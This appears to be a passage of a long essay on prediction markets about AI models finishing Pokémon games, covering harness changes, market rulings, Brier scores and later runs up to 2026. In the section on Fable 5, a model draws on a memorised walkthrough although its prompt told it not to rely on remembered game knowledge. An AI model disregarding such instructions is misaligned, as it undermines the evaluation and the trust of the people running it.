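In the other change, Joel Z fixed a bug in the map. The player can cut down certain trees after getting HM01, an item that teaches Pokémon the move Cut. If Gemini put HM01 into storage, the harness started treating those trees as impassable.

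Both changes fit Sketchy's allowance for general improvements, because they would apply anywhere in the game and didn't give Gemini directions or puzzle solutions. The tree fix is harder to judge, since a wrongly marked tree could have blocked the route indefinitely. But the fix would then have been correcting false information from the harness, which is different from giving Gemini a hint. Google described the harness for this run as fixed, which is true of its design, although some of its code changed.

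### The resolution on 10 June

On 7 June the Manifold market stood at 85%, with 84 traders and about Ṁ15,000 traded. One purchase of Ṁ1,000 had earlier raised the price from 79% to 85%. At an average price of about Ṁ0.82 per share, the buyer would have received about 1,220 shares, for a profit of roughly Ṁ220 if the market resolved YES or a loss of Ṁ1,000 if it resolved NO.

By then Gemini was probably close to finishing. The run lasted 406.5 hours, or almost 17 days, so it would have ended around 8 June if there were no pauses.

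Bradshaw reported the second win and confirmed that Joel Z had made no further changes. He was the traders' main source of information about the harness. He also appears to have had a stake in the ruling, since Manifold shows a Ṁ500 purchase of YES beside one of his comments in the June argument. But he reported MrCheeze's objection in the same comment as the win, and in May he had been the one to argue that the first completion should not count.

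Sketchy asked for a link to the Discord conversation. This worried a trader called AhronMaline, who acknowledged that Gemini had received a lot of help but thought Sketchy should not reconsider after explicitly saying that the run counted. "I bet based on that," AhronMaline wrote. Sketchy answered that the delay was only to verify that the harness had not changed further, and resolved the market YES on 10 June.

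AhronMaline had a good case for holding Sketchy to the ruling, since reversing it after the win would have punished people for believing the person in charge. But someone who had bought NO in March, expecting "minimal" programmatic help to exclude an automatic map, had also relied on Sketchy's words, and the ruling of 4 June moved some of the risk onto that trader. According to Manifold's stored copy of the market from 2 July, the most successful trader made Ṁ882 and the next made Ṁ414.

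In a closing comment, Sketchy wrote that Gemini had driven the game enough to count and that a large language model "making its own decisions" had beaten Pokémon, but accepted that some people might consider the map too much. The original criteria set a slightly different test, which limited programmatic help whether or not the model made the decisions. A map passes Sketchy's test fairly easily because it gives the model information and lets the model choose what to do. Claude's navigator arguably does worse because it chose the individual steps to a destination.

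Sketchy also thought that Pokémon was not a particularly good benchmark and had already lost its value for comparing models because of "Goodharting". The term refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people start aiming for it. Developers could get further in the game by improving their harnesses, so progress no longer showed which model was better. Sketchy was still impressed, remembering when it was unclear whether a language model could complete a sudoku.

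### How other markets settled

BraydonDymm's market, on whether another LLM would beat *Pokémon Red* before Claude, resolved YES on 12 June. It had stayed open after Gemini's first win, although someone had posted congratulations there. Around the time it resolved, a trader wrote on Manifold, "o3 beat pokemon red". That was probably the reason for the resolution, because the rules named *Red* and Gemini had played *Blue*, but BraydonDymm gave no explanation and Gemini's second win had come only a few days earlier. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* confirms that o3 finished the game, in 18,184 steps; Claude didn't finish until 2026.

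The o3 win also raised the question of how much the harness helped. One trader had said that o3 was playing with "the Gemini harness", although Bradshaw described o3's mapping tool as different but similar. BraydonDymm's rules allowed any amount of help that was in place at the start, so resolving that market did not require anyone to compare how much different tools helped.

A user called SaviorofPlant borrowed Sketchy's criteria for one answer in the market on Claude's fourth run, which had 111 traders and about Ṁ98,000 of trading. The answer was that another model would beat the Champion "following criteria like" Sketchy's. It resolved YES, as did a separate answer about another model beating the Champion before Claude in a run started after Claude 4's release. Sketchy's judgement on the map therefore also mattered to traders in this market.

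Other answers on the same market were much easier to settle. SaviorofPlant had asked whether Claude would reach Lavender Town before step 55,000. The stream went down for several days around that point, but the developer's logs showed Claude in the town at message 52,279, and the answer resolved YES. Loose wording caused trouble for another answer, on whether Claude would use Dig on a ship, the SS Anne. Dig is both an attack and a way out of a cave, and a trader who had just spent Ṁ947 on YES hoped that using it in battle would count. SaviorofPlant had meant outside battle but admitted that the wording did not make this clear.

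No known record shows how Steve Sokolowski treated the 2 May completion or how his market on completion dates settled. His more relaxed rules on prompt changes might have allowed the boulder sub-agent. But Joel Z's instruction to stay on floor B3F seems to break Sokolowski's ban on telling the model to take a specific action, and the hint about talking to the Rocket Grunt twice may have broken it too. On a strict reading of his rules, Sokolowski should also have rejected the first run and waited for the second.

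### What a ruling does to a forecaster's score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the scores for two prices that Manifold listed for Sokolowski's market on 19 April, and for the price of Sketchy's market on 7 June.

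| Forecast | Probability | Score if YES | Score if NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model finishes by 8 May | 4% | 0.9216 | 0.0016 |
| A model finishes by 15 June | 7% | 0.8649 | 0.0049 |
| A qualifying run by the end of 2025 | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |

The accuracy of the traders' 4% forecast for 8 May depends on whether Gemini's first run counts, even though its play is the same either way. If the run counts, the traders were badly wrong, with a Brier score of (1 − 0.04)² = 0.9216. If it doesn't, they were almost perfectly right, with a score of 0.04² = 0.0016. The scores for the next three deadlines, 15, 23 and 31 May, when the prices were 4%, 5% and 6%, also depend on whether the first run counts. Averaged over all four deadlines, the score is about 0.91 if it counts and 0.002 if it doesn't.

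If the second run counts, the ruling on the first makes no difference from 15 June onwards. Gemini had finished by then either way, so the 7% forecast scores 0.8649. Rejecting the May completion therefore excuses the traders' low prices in May but not in the second half of June.

Rejecting the second run would not have resolved Sketchy's market NO. Other models would still have had more than six months to finish in an acceptable way, and the 85% forecast would have scored 0.7225 only if none did.

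The market's price also combined a forecast about Gemini with a forecast about Sketchy. Suppose a trader was 95% sure that Gemini would finish and 90% sure that Sketchy would then accept the run. Ignoring later runs, the trader should have put the chance of YES at 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, very close to the actual price. Someone who was certain that Sketchy would keep to the 4 June ruling but only 85% sure of Gemini would have reached nearly the same number.

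## Later runs with less help, and later forecasts, mid-2025 to 2026

When Sketchy accepted Gemini's second run in June 2025, nobody had tested Gemini without its map and sub-agents. Over the next year, newer models finished Pokémon games with much less help. Those runs settle part of the traders' dispute, but they are limited evidence of how much the 2025 harness helped, because the models had also improved.

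### Claude from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.5, which started *Red* in late 2025, got much further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its pace was very uneven. It took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., a large office building, and about 50,000 more to get through it. To move on, it had to pick up a key card from the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 usually overlooked the card, mistook it for a person, or assumed that items on the floor were worthless. Later it spent 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, where switches move the barriers.

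Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone, where traders had expected Claude's run to end, in only about 8,000 steps. It searched exhaustively and kept written notes, much as Julian Bradshaw had suggested Claude might. It left behind an item it needed for a later move, but used its notes to find its way back quickly. MrCheeze, who had given Claude no chance there, may still have been right about the Claude of June 2025, which was worse at taking notes.

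Opus 4.5 then got stuck in Victory Road and was still there at around 230,000 steps. Its successor, Opus 4.6, started over in early 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. David Hershey changed Claude's harness fairly often, but a drop that large probably came mostly from the model. Opus 4.6 then got stuck in the same cave for months.

Both models had trouble with the boulder switches. A switch looks like a small circle on the floor, and some viewers concluded that Claude couldn't see it. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, which became less practical with each later puzzle. Another viewer thought the problem was more about reasoning, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different but dismissed it as an item or decoration, and rarely thought to find the switch before moving the boulder. It once wrote down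 what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but later deleted the note while tidying its memory.

This makes Gemini's boulder sub-agent look more important, because its prompt reportedly included the step that Opus 4.6 kept missing, which was to look at the switches first. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of the puzzles without the sub-agent, so it may have needed the reminder less.

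Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May 2026. It could recognise the switches, although it once took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder left, towards a switch it had already recorded. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig early in the run. Earlier Claudes had used that move to escape from caves when they got confused, and leaving reset the puzzles.

By then, Hershey had added a tool to the harness for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving pictures to look at later, and he let Claude queue longer sequences of buttons in a single step. In earlier revisions, though, he had removed the critic, the visual hints and some of the general advice in the prompt. He had also lifted limits on memory files and button presses meant to prevent mistakes.

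The zoom tool seems designed for Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. The longer sequences may have mattered more, because they let Claude run away from wild Pokémon in fewer steps, which left more room in its limited memory for the puzzles. There is no known run of Opus 4.6 on the new harness, so the effect of these changes is a guess.

The longer sequences also make the step counts hard to compare. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, put the whole Opus 4.7 run at about 112,000 steps. That is the same number reported for Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion alone, so she may have used a figure from the wrong run.

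### Gemini without the map

A later Gemini model finished *Blue* in early 2026 with a much weaker harness. The harness no longer included the minimap, the prepared pathfinding and boulder sub-agents, or the calculated data about which tiles the character could walk on. Traders had objected most to these features in June 2025.

The model could still write and run Python scripts, so it could build its own pathfinder. People may disagree about how much help that is. A tool for running code is useful for almost any task, and the model has to realize it needs a pathfinder and write a working one. Sketchy's limit on "non-LLM programmatic assistance" was not written for a player that writes its own programs.

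The 2026 run shows that a language model can finish the game, including the Safari Zone, without an automatic map. We still don't know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been unable to finish without the map or would only have taken longer.

### Several models on one harness

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. They describe a system by what the model is told about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its own play, and any training for the task. Researchers can then swap the model while keeping the harness the same, or vice versa.

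The test covered *Pokémon Emerald* only as far as the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. The model receives the screen and basic facts about its Pokémon. Unlike on the streams, the game keeps running while the model reasons, so a slow model loses time.

Without a harness, leading models completed effectively 0% of the course. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in dialogue loops. The organisers' harness included a conventional pathfinder, a store of long-term notes, and sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles, getting unstuck, and checking whether the model had really completed a goal. With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished the course in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes.

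Whether a model made any progress therefore depended on the harness, but the choice of model still changed the time taken severalfold. Neither the model nor the harness would have finished alone, so it doesn't make much sense to assign each a percentage of the result.

The result for coding agents is better evidence of which kinds of help matter. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are general harnesses in which a model writes software. Karten and colleagues connected them to the game with tools that included pathfinding, but the agents lost track of what they had done and what came next. The organisers blamed weak long-term memory and insufficiently detailed plans. If that is right, the traders of 2025 may have paid too little attention to Gemini's summaries and goals, which they hardly discussed. But the two kinds of harness differ in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect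 of memory.

The paper is less reliable on the streams. It says they had no explicit mechanism for a model to evaluate its own decisions, but Claude had a critic in early 2025 and Gemini had Guidance Gemini. It correctly notes that "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definition. For example, GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, about a fifth of the number Opus 4.6 took just to reach Victory Road, but the two harnesses counted different things.

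Measuring speed within the game avoids some of this trouble. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts frames, which the Game Boy draws at about 60 per second. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in *Blue* after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time, and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. A market on whether a model would get the badge would have resolved the same way for Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

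At the other extreme, a harness can do so much that the player doesn't need to be a language model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported on a program that finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of choices. Drawing up such a list is already part of playing the game. Claude Opus 5 also coached the program through dead ends.

### Fable 5 and the walkthrough in its memory

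In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model worked from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or game-state data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with extra tools. Anthropic published a time-lapse of the whole game but no harness code, step count or number of attempts, so outsiders could not tell what "minimal" covered.

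Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, tested the first part of the claim on 13 July. Hu's harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and the model's own notes. The model could press buttons and rewrite the notes, and it summarised its history every 20 turns. Playing a Chinese fan translation, it won the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It had reached the next road when the run hit its 2,000-turn cap, at a total cost of $73.50.

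Hu wrote that the game never paused while the model was thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the in-game clock, which advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours. Whether it paused matters little in a game where enemies wait for the player's turn, and it doesn't change the main result that Fable 5 could read the screen and navigate without the data earlier models had relied on. However, a single run to the first badge does not test the caves and puzzles where earlier Claude models got stuck.

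Hu then read the logs and found that Fable 5 knew the plot in advance. At turn 78 it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander, and that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop and deliver it. The game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. Later the model recognised a minor trainer by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. The prompt had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games.

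A harness limits what a model receives during a run, but not what it learned beforehand. A model that has memorized a walkthrough already has directions like those a developer might put in a prompt. This objection seemed weak in early 2025, when models could recall the plot but couldn't find the stairs. Models with better vision can act on what they recall, so the same knowledge helps them more.

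Memory may also have affected the original race between the streams. One follower thought Gemini took an early lead over Claude because it remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side. Gemini's harness also labelled such trees, so it is hard to tell whether the memory or the labels helped more.

Hu tried the same approach on other games. In *Pokémon Crystal*, Fable 5 failed to cross an early road in 763 turns, including several restarts. Hu attributed this to the model remembering the game's plot only in outline. A run of *Pokémon Sapphire*, described in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, went better, and the model again wrote out much of the story in advance. Hu also chose *The Brave Wanderer*, a fan-made game released in January 2026 in which the player works for Team Rocket. The model had probably read no guide to it.

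| Game, 2,000 turns each | First badge | Point reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FireRed* | Turn 1,785 | Road after the first gym town | $73.50 |
| *Sapphire* | About turn 1,110 | Facing the second gym leader | $93.87 |
| Team Rocket game | Not reached | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

Hu estimated that Fable 5's progress in the Team Rocket game amounted to 40 to 60 minutes of human play, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in *FireRed*. It wrote that something was "blocked" 905 times, up from 264. It walked past a Pokémon Center but could not work out where the building was when a quest sent it there hours later. It still took notes as regularly as before and invented a notation for drawing maps in text.

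These comparisons suggest that remembered guides helped a lot, but they don't measure how much. Hu acknowledged that the Team Rocket game also has a harder opening maze, and there was only one run of each game. Before the *Sapphire* run, Hu had changed the harness slightly, letting the model organise its notes freely and dropping the advice to press only a few buttons at a time. Hu credited the faster badge mostly to these changes, which seems too confident because the game had changed as well.

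A cleaner test would keep the look and rules of *FireRed* but rearrange the map, which Hu planned to do next. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) comes fairly close with *Pokémon Brown*, a fan-made game that runs on *Red*'s engine but has a new region and story. Guides to fan-made games can end up in training text too, so such tests reduce the problem but may not remove it.

### Forecasts tied to Claude's stream

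Some forecasters avoided the argument over Gemini's harness by asking only about Claude's stream, though Hershey could still change the harness that stream used.

The forecasting site Metaculus opened the first such question, *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025), on 11 March 2025. Five forecasters gave a median date of 13 July 2025, about ten months too early. The middle half of their probability fell between 12 June and 4 September, and they gave only a 4.9% chance of a finish after 2025.

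The stored copy with these numbers doesn't date the forecast, which is probably from spring 2025, since a quarter of the probability fell before 12 June. A later copy from Metaculus shows eight forecasters and an estimate beyond 31 December 2025, so the group eventually corrected its forecast.

The earlier forecast implies a 95.1% chance that Claude would finish by the end of 2025. Claude didn't finish, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.951², or about 0.90. That is nearly as bad as the Manifold traders' 4% for a finish by 8 May, if Gemini's first run counts. The traders underestimated what a developer could achieve by adding tools, while the Metaculus forecasters overestimated Claude without them. On 19 April, the traders gave any model a 7% chance of finishing by 15 June, while the Metaculus forecasters gave Claude alone about 25% by 12 June. Both groups were small, so this is weak evidence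 about forecasters in general.

A commenter who had followed both years thought Metaculus did much better with its 2026 question. From February on, forecasters mostly expected a finish in May or June, and Claude finished in May. The commenter also took some blame for the optimism of 2025, having regularly posted updates and personal impressions that others relied on.

In January 2026 Cotra made a more demanding forecast, giving about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model could have no special training for the game, and its harness could give no more help than the one on Claude's stream. In August she judged that this had happened, citing Opus 4.7's completion of *Red* and Fable 5's completion of *FireRed* in about 50 hours. If she is right, her Brier score for this forecast is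 (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

Opus 4.7 is weak evidence for her verdict, even leaving aside the doubtful step count, because a ten-year-old would not normally need most of a day to push a boulder once. Fable 5 is better evidence, since Hu put an ordinary human playthrough at about 25 hours, and 50 hours is plausible for a child. Hu's own run was similarly slow, taking 6 hours 45 minutes to cover what a person would play in 2.5 to 3 hours.

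Cotra was interested in games mainly because they can show how well a model learns while playing, which is harder to judge when the model remembers a walkthrough. In the unfamiliar Team Rocket game, Fable 5 took 8 hours 43 minutes to cover what would take a human at most an hour. A ten-year-old with no guide would probably have beaten it easily. This doesn't overturn Cotra's verdict, because her wording allowed a game that the model already knew.
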